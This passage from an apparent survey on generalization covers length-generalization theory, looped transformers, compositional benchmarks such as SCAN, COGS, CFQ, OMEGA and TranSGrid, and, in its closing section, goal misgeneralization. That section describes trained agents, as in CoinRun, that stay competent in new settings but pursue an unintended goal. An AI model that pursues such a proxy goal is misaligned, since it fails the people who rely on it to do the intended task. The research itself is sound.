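Sorting shows how this can happen. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues classed it among the tasks that generalize well to longer inputs. But *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) found that two-layer transformers trained on sequences of one fixed length learned one of two methods, depending on their initial weights. Both methods had almost no training error, but only one worked on longer sequences. The other failed on kinds of input that are rare at the training length and more common in longer sequences. The change in size had also changed the mix of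 structures, much as longer random sums contain more long carry chains. Since every training sequence had the same length, the third condition of the conjecture may not have held.

This could also plausibly explain why Zhou, Alon and colleagues got such different results from runs with the same training error, though nobody has shown that their addition models learned different methods.

### What Huang and colleagues proved

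Huang and colleagues turned the conjecture into a theorem by replacing RASP-L with languages that have exact definitions. The simplest is C-RASP, short for Counting RASP. A C-RASP program counts how many tokens so far satisfy some condition, then adds, subtracts and compares the counts. For example, a string has more a's than b's if

#a − #b > 0

where # stands for the number of occurrences so far. A program can also check that brackets balance with at most four levels of nesting. At every point, the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones must be between 0 and 4, and at the end it must be 0. For transformers with absolute encodings, an extended version also allows conditions on nearby tokens and on regularly repeating positions.

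The theorem concerns an idealized learner. For each training length n, it chooses a transformer Tₙ that gives the right answer on every input up to that length, with a preference for simple solutions. It doesn't model the gradual adjustments of real training, or the random initial weights that made such a difference in the experiments. If f is the task, the guarantee is roughly:

f has a C-RASP program ⇒ there is a length N such that, for every n > N, Tₙ also agrees with f on the longer test inputs

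In other words, the transformers chosen for ever longer training inputs eventually settle on one method that keeps working.

If no such program exists, the idealized learner has no such guarantee, as with copying a text that contains repeated words. When no words repeat, a model can keep its place by finding the last word it copied and moving on to the next. If that word occurs five times, this method doesn't identify which occurrence the model has reached. Huang and colleagues note that in Kazemnejad and colleagues' experiments with this kind of copying, models with absolute encodings or no encoding did not succeed at twice the training length.

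A theorem like this helps predict which tasks are promising. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls the C-RASP framework the most predictive account of length generalization its authors know of. But the theorem doesn't help choose a training length, because it proves that N exists without giving its value.

### How long training inputs must be

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, asked whether anyone could calculate a sufficient training length in advance. They give the learner very favorable conditions. It sees the right answer for every string up to some length and knows that the correct program has a size of at most c. The training strings must then be long enough to distinguish the correct program from every other program of that size. The length this requires is

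ℓ(c) = max { length of the shortest string on which P and Q differ }

where the maximum covers all pairs of programs P and Q of size at most c that differ on at least one string. If the training strings are shorter, two programs can fit all of them and still disagree on a longer string.

For C-RASP, Yang and colleagues proved that no computable function g satisfies ℓ(c) ≤ g(c) for every c. This holds even for depth-two programs, which can count the positions where an earlier count met some condition. It also holds for two-layer transformers that don't round numbers inside attention.

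The proof uses equations such as x · y = z, whose solutions must be whole numbers. Yang and colleagues show how to turn any system of such equations into a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the counts of its different symbols form a solution. If a computable g existed, a computer could run the program on every string up to length g(c) to find out whether it accepts any, and so whether the equations have a solution. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can determine this for all such equations.

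This result rules out a general formula for how long training inputs need to be for every task of a given complexity. Transformers may still be able to learn to count or check brackets from short examples.

The situation is better for transformers that round every number to a fixed precision, as real computers do. For these, Yang and colleagues found that the required length is at most exponential:

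ℓ = 2^poly(p, d, L)

Here p is the number of bits of precision, d the width of the model, L the number of layers, and "poly" some polynomial. In the worst case, much shorter strings are not enough. For example, a program might accept a string only if it contains at least 2ᵖ a's. With p = 20, that is 1,048,576 a's, and on any shorter string the program behaves exactly like one that rejects everything.

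That example is long but very repetitive. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* therefore measures strings by the length of a compressed description, such as "a, repeated 1,048,576 times", and obtains a polynomial bound for restricted versions of C-RASP. It is unclear how much this helps in practice, since a model still has to process the million tokens.

Real training sets don't contain every string up to a given length, either. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, studied a learner that sees N random strings of length up to K. They first proved that for any two fixed-precision transformers T and T′ of given sizes, there is a length C such that

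T and T′ agree on all strings up to length C ⇒ T and T′ agree on all strings

The reason is that such a transformer can pass through only a limited number of internal stages as it reads, and it can't return to a stage it has left. Strings of length C are long enough to reach all of these stages.

Their main result for random strings is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate at every test length from K upward is at most

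error ≤ ρB / (N · a(K)), where a(K) = Pr(Bin(K, 1/s) ≥ C)

Here s is the number of different symbols and ρ = s/(s − 1). B grows as the task and the model become more complex and as δ gets smaller. Bin(K, 1/s) is the number of successes in K independent attempts that each succeed with probability 1/s. In the proof, each success moves the comparison between the learned model and the correct one to a new stage, so a(K) is a lower bound on the chance that a random training string is long enough to be fully informative.

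Suppose there are two symbols and C is 15. With training strings of length 15, a(K) is 2⁻¹⁵, or about 1 in 33,000. With strings of length 30, it is 0.57, so doubling the length reduces the number of examples needed for the same guarantee by a factor of almost 19,000. Doubling the length again, to 60, brings a(K) close to 1 but reduces the number of examples needed by only 43%. A developer with a fixed token budget should therefore use longer examples up to a point and more examples after that.

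The theorem doesn't cover the addition models of Zhou, Alon and colleagues, although their result looks similar. Training on 40-digit addition worked far better for them than training on 10-digit addition. The theorem assumes no positional encoding, random strings and an idealized learner that fits the training data perfectly. C is also not a realistic training length. Henry and colleagues give two formulas for it and use the smaller value. For a model with 16-bit numbers and attention heads of 64 numbers, the first formula gives a value with more than 300 digits. The value from the second grows quickly with the number of symbols.

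### Looped transformers

Another approach is to change the model so it can do more computation on longer inputs. A looped transformer applies the same layers repeatedly, which provides the loop that RASP-L lacks. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) trained such models, varying the number of passes with the problem, and reported better generalization than baseline methods on tasks including parity, copying and addition. McLeish and colleagues' most accurate addition models also used loops.

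Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, proved that a looped transformer with only 280 learnable parameters can evaluate logical expressions of any length. Let X be an expression, δ(X) its depth of nesting, and F one pass through the model. For any X that still contains something to evaluate, they proved that

F(X) ≡ X and δ(F(X)) = δ(X) − 1

The sign ≡ means that the two expressions have the same value. Each pass evaluates only the innermost brackets, so an expression of depth d takes d passes. For example, the first pass turns "((1 or 0) and (not 0))" into "(1 and 1)", and the second gives 1.

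This is a theorem about weights that Ito and colleagues chose by hand, for expressions with complete brackets in which the order of the inputs to an operation doesn't matter. They also trained the same design from random initial weights on expressions of depth one and two, and it evaluated deeper ones perfectly. That is impressive for such shallow training data, but much of the solution is built into the design. Its positional encoding tracks the depth of brackets and its attention works on each innermost expression separately, so the model only has to learn a few rules. By contrast, every model that Pert and colleagues tested on ListOps, a benchmark of nested list operations, lost accuracy on expressions longer than those in training.

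Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, looked inside looped transformers with a less specialized design. One task was to start from an entity in a database and follow a chain of relations, such as from a person to an employer to a city. The training inputs had up to 12 tokens, or 11 relations. In one of the two designs, the model kept the current entity in a fixed place and moved on to the next relation with each pass. On inputs of 15 tokens, Liang, Jin and Pan could still read off every intermediate entity correctly.

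They also found an internal signal that marks whether a relation has yet to be used. At the 14th relation of a 20-token input, replacing a relation's internal state with one from after the relation was used lowered accuracy to 9.4%. Adding the signal back raised accuracy to 93.8%, the same as without interference. So the model was reusing a step it had learned on shorter inputs. On much longer inputs, these signals and the stored entities became unreliable, and the models rarely corrected their errors.

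Adding relations to the question makes the problem larger. The number of passes through the model is a separate quantity, which belongs under help given in the claim record because more passes give the model more computation to solve the problem with.

### Whether to split the size field

A single entry for size is too coarse for claims about length. Anil and colleagues kept the number of tokens fixed and still saw accuracy fall to chance. McLeish and colleagues increased the number of tokens but kept the position vectors familiar. A record that lists only "30 bits" for the first study and "20 digits to 100" for the second would omit these details, which matter most.

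McLeish and colleagues' experiments on sorting make the case even more directly. They trained models to sort lists of up to 10 numbers with up to 10 digits each, then made the numbers longer, the lists longer, or both:

| Test | FIRE | Abacus | Both encodings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers of up to 30 digits | 55.3% | 68.6% | 67.3% |
| Lists of up to 30 numbers | 21.4% | 9.7% | 21.1% |
| Both | 3.7% | 2.7% | 4.5% |

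Abacus Embeddings did better than FIRE on longer numbers and worse on longer lists. Someone told only that the test problems were "three times larger" couldn't predict which method would do better.

Size should therefore have separate entries for tokens, positions, steps and the length of the answer. For McLeish and colleagues' addition result, they would be:

| Part of size | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
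| Tokens in the question | up to 42 | up to 202 |
| Position numbers of digits, including the answer's | 1 to 120, because of random starting points | 1 to 101 |
| Steps | up to 20 columns | up to 100 columns |
| Length of the answer | up to 21 digits | up to 101 digits |

These entries can reasonably stay in one field because they usually change together and some won't apply to every task. For example, a robot that has to reach farther across a table has no answer to write out. Carry chains can stay under structure, with a note of how often long ones occur.

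The entry for steps is the hardest to fill in because it depends on the method. For parity, the number of 1s predicted the models' failures better than the total number of bits, which a person might count as the steps. For short programs, the longest chain of dependent variables was more informative than the number of lines. Researchers often can't tell which count matters until they vary each one separately, so they should report more than one if they aren't sure.

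The reference training field should also include the model's design and the format of its data, because positional encodings, loops and reversed digits can determine the result even when they are the same in training and test. The measure field should include the number of training runs and the result of each, because a single run of Zhou, Alon and colleagues' recipe could have suggested either that transformers can add 100-digit numbers or that they can't.

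## Applying the record to compositional generalization

Compositional generalization is success on new combinations of parts that each occurred in training. The idea comes from the principle of compositionality, which holds that the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. Anyone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat". Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, write a compositional task as

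f(x) = g(φ₁(c₁), …, φ_K(c_K))

The input x consists of K parts, c₁ to c_K. Each function φ turns one part into a piece of the output, and g combines the pieces. In a compositional test, the training set includes every part at least once but leaves out some combinations of parts.

The principle of compositionality allows even a phrase book that treats every sentence as a single part with its own meaning. Researchers therefore need a theory of what the parts are before they can test anything, and they have chosen different theories.

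### Five tests of compositionality

In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) separated five things researchers had meant by compositionality and designed a test for each. They used an artificial task in which a model edits strings of letters. For example, "echo" repeats the last letter and "remove_first" deletes the first of two strings, so the answer to "echo remove_first D K , E F" is "E F F". They trained LSTMs (which read text one word at a time), convolutional networks and transformers from scratch on about 85,000 such problems.

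| Test | Question | Closest field in the claim record | LSTM | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | Does the model solve new random problems? | none | 79% | 85% | 92% |
| Systematicity | Can it combine two functions that never occurred side by side? | structure | 53% | 56% | 72% |
| Productivity | Can it solve longer problems than those in training? | size | 30% | 31% | 50% |
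| Substitutivity | Does its answer stay the same when a synonym replaces a word? | surface form | 60–80% | 58–95% | 90–98% |
| Localism | Does it give the same answer when it has to work out the smaller parts first? | transferred content | 46% | 59% | 54% |
| Overgeneralization | Does it apply a rule to exceptions in the training data? | transferred content | 68% | 79% | 88% |

The higher score in the substitutivity range is for synonyms that were equally common in training, and the lower score is for pairs in which one synonym appeared only in very short problems.

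The first three tests fit the record well. The last two are about what the model learned, so they belong under transferred content. In the localism test, the researchers compare a model's answer to a whole problem with its answer when they make it solve the problem piece by piece. In the overgeneralization test, they put exceptions into the training data and check whether the model applies the general rule to them anyway, like a child who says "goed" instead of "went". A high score on this test means the model gets the exceptions wrong, which Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues take as evidence that it has learned a rule.

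The localism test may also involve a change of size. Strings in the training problems have at most five letters, but an intermediate result can be longer, and the model then has to take it as input. Some of the inconsistency could therefore come from the unfamiliar length.

*DecompSR* (McPheat, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) adapted all the tests except localism for large language models. Its problems describe where objects lie relative to each other, one pair at a time, and ask for the direction from one object to another that is one or more steps away. GPT-4o solved 99% of one-step problems, 60% of two-step problems and 21% of ten-step problems. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better at ten steps but approached chance at 100. Changing the objects' names made little difference, but translating the problems into Swedish lowered o4-mini's score on one-step problems from 99% to 30%. A model that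 is robust to new names therefore may not be robust to other changes of surface form.

When McPheat and colleagues replaced the direction words with invented ones, GPT-4o's score on one-step problems fell to 37%. The invented words mean the same as the English ones, so by the earlier definitions this looks more like a test of substitutivity than of systematicity, which is what the researchers call it. The prompt also gave no word list, so the model had to work out the new words from pairs of equivalent stories. The claim record would list a change of surface form, with the paired stories under "help given", and readers wouldn't have to know which definition of systematicity the researchers meant.

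### SCAN

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, the best-known test of this kind. It has 20,910 commands built from 13 words, and a model must translate each into a series of actions. For example, "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, including LSTMs, and divided the commands between training and test in several ways.

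| Split | Training | Test | Best average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% of all commands | the other 20% | 99.8% |
| Length | commands that take up to 22 actions | commands that take 24 to 48 | 20.8% |
| New verb, "turn left" | "turn left" alone, and all commands without it | longer commands with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| New verb, "jump" | "jump" alone, and all commands without it | longer commands with "jump" | 1.2% |

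The networks did well on the random split even with few examples. One trained on only 4% of the commands, about 840, got roughly 93% of the rest right.

The length split mainly lengthens the output, since no SCAN command has more than nine words. The four-word command "jump around left thrice" takes 24 actions. When Lake and Baroni gave the best network the correct number of actions, its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, so much of the difficulty was in stopping at the right point. The test commands also combine phrases in ways the training commands don't. For example, when both verbs are "walk", "run", "look" or "jump", the training set never joins an "around … twice" phrase to an "opposite … thrice" phrase, because the resulting command takes 25 actions, which is over the training limit.

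The two new-verb splits would have almost identical claim records, yet the best scores were 90.3% for "turn left" and 1.2% for "jump". Lake and Baroni's explanation is that the action for "turn left", LTURN, also occurs in the outputs for other commands, such as "walk left" (LTURN WALK). The networks had therefore seen LTURN in many sequences, while JUMP occurred only in the output for "jump" by itself. So the structure field should describe combinations in the outputs as well as in the inputs.

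Adding 8 longer commands with "jump" to the training set raised accuracy on the others to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%. Lake and Baroni interpreted this as powerful generalization, but of a different kind from that of a person, who would need to know only what "jump" means. They concluded that the networks could not extract systematic rules from their training data.

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalization. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) tested new arrangements of familiar words instead of the new verb and the longer sequences, and found considerable, but still not systematic, generalization.

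### COGS

COGS, the benchmark for translating sentences into logical formulas, has 21 kinds of generalization with 1,000 test sentences each. In 18 of them, a familiar word appears in a sentence pattern that is itself familiar, like "hedgehog" as an object. The *COGS* paper calls these cases lexical and the other three structural:

- **A phrase in a new position.** In training, phrases like "on the plate" describe only objects, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate". In the test they describe subjects, as in "The cake on the table burned".
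- **Deeper nesting of clauses.** "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced" becomes "Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced".
- **Deeper nesting of descriptions.** "The ball in the bottle on the table" becomes "the ball in the bottle on the table on the floor".

Kim and Linzen trained small networks from scratch. On average, transformers got 35% of the generalization set right and the two kinds of LSTM got 32% and 16%, but nearly all of the correct answers were on lexical cases, and accuracy on structural cases was at or near zero. A transformer with five times as many parameters did no better overall. Giving the networks 100 examples of each key word instead of one improved their scores significantly, but examples could be added this way only for the lexical cases.

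Only 3 of the 21 cases in COGS are structural, so a model could fail all of them and still score 18/21, or 86%. The pretrained models T5 and BART score 82.9% and 78.6%, which means they could be failing completely on new structures. A claim about COGS needs separate scores for the structural cases and the other 18.

The claim record would also divide the structural group. Deeper nesting repeats a familiar step more often, so it belongs under size. Its errors also look like those in length generalization. In 90.3% of the errors on deeper nesting, the networks ended their answer too early. Only putting a phrase in a new position changes the structure while leaving the size about the same.

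*Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* (2022) dismisses the lexical cases as smart template filling. That seems right for "hedgehog", since a model only has to put a new word into a slot it has already learned. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) reports that many kinds of network could by then handle the lexical cases, but that the structural cases required systems that explicitly represent sentence structure.

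### CFQ and compound divergence

SCAN and COGS leave hand-picked combinations out of training. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much the combinations in training and test differ overall. Its dataset, CFQ, contains 239,357 questions about films, people and companies, which a model must translate into database queries. A program built the questions from 443 rules and recorded which rules it used for each one. Keysers and colleagues call the rules atoms and combinations of them compounds. They then looked for ways to divide the questions so that each atom is about as common in test as in training, but the frequencies of the compounds differ.

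The compound divergence between the two sets is

D = 1 − Σ pₖ^0.1 qₖ^0.9

Here pₖ is compound k's share of all compounds in the training set, and qₖ is its share in the test set. If the two shares are equal for every compound, the sum is 1 and the divergence is 0. If the sets have no compounds in common, the divergence is 1.

Suppose every question combines one of two patterns, "Who … this film?" or "Did Nolan … this film?", with one of two verbs, "direct" or "produce". This gives four compounds:

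| Share in training: who directed / who produced / did Nolan direct / did Nolan produce | Share in test, in the same order | Compound divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 25% / 25% / 25% / 25% | 25% / 25% / 25% / 25% | 0 |
| 25% / 25% / 25% / 25% | 0 / 50% / 50% / 0 | 0.07 |
| 45% / 5% / 5% / 45% | 5% / 45% / 45% / 5% | 0.15 |
| 49% / 1% / 1% / 49% | 0 / 50% / 50% / 0 | 0.32 |
| 50% / 0 / 0 / 50% | 0 / 50% / 50% / 0 | 1 |

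For the third row, the calculation is

D = 1 − (2 × 0.45^0.1 × 0.05^0.9 + 2 × 0.05^0.1 × 0.45^0.9) = 1 − (0.125 + 0.722) ≈ 0.15

In every row, each pattern and each verb accounts for half the questions in both sets, so the atoms don't differ at all. The small exponent on p makes the measure depend mostly on whether a compound occurs in training at all, which is why the last two rows are so far apart. With exponents of 0.5, the third row would have a divergence of 0.40. (The real calculation also gives less weight to compounds that nearly always occur inside a larger one.)

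Keysers and colleagues trained an LSTM and two kinds of transformer, and all three got at least 97% of the questions right on a random split. On splits with a compound divergence of about 0.7, their average accuracies ranged from 14.9% to 18.9%. Across many splits, compound divergence explained 81 to 88% of the variation in accuracy, while the difference in length between training and test explained 11 to 22%. *-CFQ* (2020) reports that the accuracy of networks designed for compositional generalization also falls as compound divergence rises.

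Compound divergence is a much better measure of distance than total variation on whole questions, which is 1 whenever two sets share no questions. But when Keysers and colleagues split the questions by answer length, accuracy was lower than expected from a compound divergence of 0.18, presumably because length matters separately. The measure also doesn't identify which combinations a model can't handle. Kim and Linzen object that a CFQ split may not correspond to any principled linguistic difference, so they chose combinations that never occur in training. And nobody can compute the measure for web text, because that requires knowing the rules that produced the data.

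### What later training changed

The early networks learned only from the benchmark's training set. Pretraining raised scores, but a pretrained model may already have seen the test's held-out combinations, as T5 probably had with "hedgehog". Xu, Wang and Wang call this combination leakage.

To avoid it, they show a model every example and ask for a program that produces them all. In their task, each letter of a four-letter string controls four squares of a 4-by-4 grid. A program scores 100 if it treats each letter separately and makes no errors, and 0 if it is no better than a list of the examples. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 95.7 when each letter controlled a row, 27.3 when each controlled a column and 0.7 when each controlled four random squares. The three versions are equally compositional and differ only in layout. Rows are presumably easiest because a model reads the grid as text, line by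 line.

Changes to the networks also improved results. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reports substantially better results on SCAN than other recurrent networks had achieved. *Lexicon Learning for Few-Shot Neural Sequence Modeling* (2021) adds a mechanism that translates individual words, which improved LSTMs' results on SCAN and COGS.

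Lake and Baroni reported the most important result for their original claims in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). Their method, meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), trains an ordinary transformer on a long series of small tasks. Word meanings change from task to task, so memorizing them doesn't help, and the network has to work out a new combination from a few examples. Its error rate was below 1% on SCAN's new-verb split and the lexical cases in COGS, but it got none of SCAN's longer commands or COGS's structural cases right.

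*Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (An and Du, 2026) credits MLC with human-like systematicity when training specifically targets compositional skills. An and Du took a related approach with small transformers on commands like SCAN's. They penalized a model when a simple function couldn't predict its internal representation of a phrase from its representations of the phrase's parts. This penalty improved accuracy on new combinations, while adding layers made little difference.

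The claim that neural networks can't learn systematic rules was too broad, though it fairly described the networks Lake and Baroni tested in 2017. MLC changed the reference training by having its network practice using new words on a great many tasks, so the "jump" test was new in its details but familiar as a kind of task. The results are consistent once both records list the training. The network trained with MLC still failed on longer answers and new structures.

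### OMEGA and the proofs of October 2026

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of testing to competition-style mathematics. A program generates its problems from 40 templates covering arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry and logic. The benchmark has three axes, based on the philosopher Margaret Boden's classification of creativity.

**Exploratory** problems need the same method as the training problems, but on a harder case. For example, a model might train on counting rectangles in a regular octagon and then be tested on a 12-sided polygon. In the claim record, this is mostly a change of size.

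**Compositional** problems change the structure of the task by requiring two methods that the model practiced separately. For example, a model that practiced finding the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and the roots of polynomials has to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.

**Transformative** problems look familiar but need a different method. One example is

x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0

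The model was trained on listing possible fractions and testing each one, but that method doesn't work here. The substitution x = t − 2/t turns the equation into t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4, which is quadratic in t⁵. This also counts as a change of structure.

Sun, Hu and colleagues first tested four leading models of early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini. The models scored near 100% on the easiest problems and near zero on the hardest. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small model, on 1,000 problems for each experiment.

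| Axis | Gain on familiar problems | Gain on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 61 percentage points in logic puzzles; 31 in geometry | 53 in logic puzzles; 8 in geometry |
| Compositional | nearly 70 points for the angles and diagonals of rotated polygons; 16 for pattern matching | usually small, such as 6 points; none for divisors combined with polynomial roots |
| Transformative | up to 56 points | accuracy mostly stayed near zero; a loss of 30 points on matrix problems |

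The exploratory gains also disappeared quickly as difficulty increased. On greatest common divisor problems, training on the four easiest levels left accuracy at the fifth level unchanged at 3%.

The compositional results are harder to interpret than they look in the table, because pattern-matching accuracy rose only from 6% to 22%. A model that gets 22% of pattern-matching problems right will fail most problems that combine pattern matching with something else, even if combining skills is easy for it. A researcher can show that combining is the obstacle only if the model first scores high on each skill separately.

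The only notable transformative gain was 10 points, in one setting. Sun, Hu and colleagues read the model's solutions and found that it still used the familiar method, which happened to work on some simpler variants. They concluded that reinforcement learning struggles to produce new ways of solving problems.

In October 2026, OpenAI released AI proofs of several famous open problems. One was the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard. Scott Aaronson reported that month in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. This plainly contradicts the summary of OMEGA as "AI can't find unconventional strategies."

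OMEGA's actual result still stands. A 7-billion-parameter model from 2024 rarely found a new method after reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems with familiar solutions. The proof shows that an AI system can find a new method, but not which part of the system's training made that possible, which is the question OMEGA's experiments addressed.

One model's failure is weak evidence about other models, although one success is enough to refute the claim that models can't do a task. A report of a failure therefore has to include the model's name, its version and the date of the test. The claim record had no place for these details, which should go in the reference training field, next to the model's design.

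### When a test is fair

A failure is also uninformative if the training data didn't contain enough information to determine the rule the researcher intended. The letter-transformation test with a symbol absent from training was unfair in this sense.

Most cases are less clear, because any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. Suppose the training data contain "walk", "walk twice", "run", "run twice" and "jump", each paired with its actions. If "twice" works the same way for every verb, "jump twice" must mean JUMP JUMP. But the data also fit a language in which "jump" is irregular, and real languages have many irregular verbs.

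Fairness therefore depends on which rules a learner may reasonably consider. Let H be the set of those rules. A test is fair relative to H if

h(x) = h′(x) for every test input x

whenever h and h′ are both in H and both fit the training data. SCAN's "jump" test is fair if H contains only languages without irregular verbs. Lake and Baroni acknowledged that a network might lack evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, which is why they tried adding longer "jump" commands to the training set.

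The COGS test that puts a phrase in a new position is similar. The training sentences fit both the rule that any noun phrase can take a description like "on the table" and the rule that only objects can. Kim and Linzen chose the test because children learn the more general rule, probably without hearing descriptions in every position. A network without a child's expectations about language might have no bias toward that rule.

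They also ask whether the nesting test is fair in another sense, because its sentences go up to 12 levels deep and people can follow only about three to five. The networks also failed at three to five levels, so the limits of human comprehension don't justify their failures.

In *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (September 2026), Qi, Ye and Bian worry about what even fair tests omit, and describe three common simplifications. First, the parts barely affect each other, as in SCAN, where "jump" produces the same action whatever comes before it. Second, many tests rely on longer inputs as the only evidence of generalization. Third, the question often specifies which actions to take, so the model never has to choose them.

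Qi and colleagues' own task, TranSGrid, avoids all three. A model receives two 6-by-6 boards of digits and must turn the first into the second by shifting rows and columns or rotating small blocks. A later move can undo or hide the effect of an earlier one, and any sequence that produces the target counts as correct. Qi and colleagues trained seven transformers from scratch on 30 million examples of one to nine moves.

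| Test for the largest model | Share solved with one attempt | Share solved with eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary new problems | 79.6% | 80.2% |
| TranSGrid, where moves interact | 55.3% | 61.6% |
| Variant with moves on separate parts of the board | 78.4% | 79.9% |
| Variant that supplies every move except the last | 65.3% | 78.4% |

All four tests include sequences of up to 12 moves, but the gap between the first two also appears at lengths within the training range, so length can't explain it. The third row is good evidence that interactions between moves cause much of the difficulty, because the number of moves is the same.

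Qi and colleagues also conclude that supplying the moves brings performance back to roughly the ordinary level. This is true with eight attempts, but with one attempt the largest model remains 14 points behind. Supplying the moves also shortens the answer to a single move, so scores may rise because the answer is shorter rather than because choosing the moves was the main problem. Supplying different numbers of moves would help separate the two explanations.

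TranSGrid is fair in the sense above, since each move has a fixed effect that the training data make clear. But a model can know what every move does and still fail to find a sequence that works, just as someone can know the rules of chess and miss a mate in five. A failure on TranSGrid may therefore reflect a lack of search, which matters for a model that has to write its answer without trying out moves first.

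### Where structure is too coarse

The record is useful for separating words in familiar patterns from new patterns, and for separating both from longer inputs. It also explains why a network could fail the "jump" test in 2017 and a transformer could pass it in 2023. But several very different changes all go under "structure":

| Part of structure | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A familiar word in a familiar pattern | "hedgehog" as an object in COGS | error rate below 1% with MLC |
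| A familiar phrase in a new position | a description of the subject in COGS | no correct answers, even with MLC |
| New interactions between familiar steps | moves that cancel each other in TranSGrid | 55.3%, compared with 79.6% on ordinary problems |
| A different method for a familiar kind of problem | transformative problems in OMEGA | mostly near zero for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |

These should be separate entries, like the parts of size. Compound divergence can quantify the first two when a program with known rules generated the data. No comparable measure exists for the last two, so a researcher can only describe the interaction or the method in words.

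Even with separate entries, some classifications depend on which grammar is assumed. If the grammar has one rule for all noun phrases, "The cake on the table burned" combines only familiar rules. If it has separate rules for subjects and objects, the same sentence needs a rule that never occurred in training. Two linguists could fill in the structure field differently and both be correct, so the entry should name the grammar or list of rules it relies on.

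## Applying the record to goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization happens when a trained agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. For example, a robot might be trained to bring coffee to its owner, who always sits in the same chair. When a guest takes the chair, the robot skillfully carries the coffee to the guest. Its skill worked in the new situation but its goal was wrong, so there is no good answer to whether the robot "generalized".

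### CoinRun and its relatives

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The best known uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin always lay at the right end, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level.

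The reward was correct throughout, since the agent got points only for touching the coin, never for reaching the wall. But "get the coin" and "run to the right" led to the same behavior in every training level, so the agent could not learn from the points which of the two was intended.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin moved in some levels. Moving it in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem, and moving it in more helped further. They also calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would touch it by accident. Even the agent trained without any moved coins missed the coin less often than such an agent would, so it may not have ignored the coin completely. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with ten training runs and found nearly identical scores whether the coin was visible or not, so any attraction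 to the coin itself was probably weak.

Shah and colleagues varied the training differently, placing every coin at random within the last fifth of the level. Their agent then found coins anywhere in a level, including far from any training position. So the training levels only had to make "run to the right" a slightly worse strategy than "get the coin", without covering all the test positions.

This sometimes takes more variety. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, a mouse learned to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a small region around the corner during training, the mouse still headed for the corner in the test. It stopped relying on location only when the region was quite large.

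In a third game, the mouse had to reach a yellow line. In the test, it could choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This shows which rule the training method tends to produce, but it isn't a fair test of whether the mouse learned the intended rule, because nothing in training favored shape over color or the reverse.

### What counts as the wrong goal

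Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for reinforcement learning only. The agent must earn a low reward in the new environment while behaving as if it were optimizing some other reward. Shah and colleagues give a definition that covers any learning system. It has three parts:

- A model is **capable** of a task if a little further training or a better prompt would make it do the task well.
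- Its behavior is **consistent with a goal** in some setting if it already does the corresponding task well there.
- **Goal misgeneralization** occurs if, in the test setting, the model is capable of the intended goal, but its behavior is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

Under the definition, the model must be able to do the intended task, which distinguishes a wrong goal from a lack of skill. The model doesn't have to represent a goal internally or want anything.

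An example from Shah and colleagues shows the difference. An agent learned to visit colored spheres in a particular order, which it could learn by following an expert. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still navigated well but followed the anti-expert from one penalty to the next, which is goal misgeneralization. It did far worse than an agent that moves at random, although it could see the penalties.

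Several of the other examples begin with a change in size. In one game, an agent collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them. In a 200-step test, they destroyed the monsters but kept collecting shields, which were now useless, so they collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes encountered situations without monsters and didn't make this mistake. The longer test repeated the same kind of step, but it also led to a situation without monsters, which had been rare in the 25-step training.

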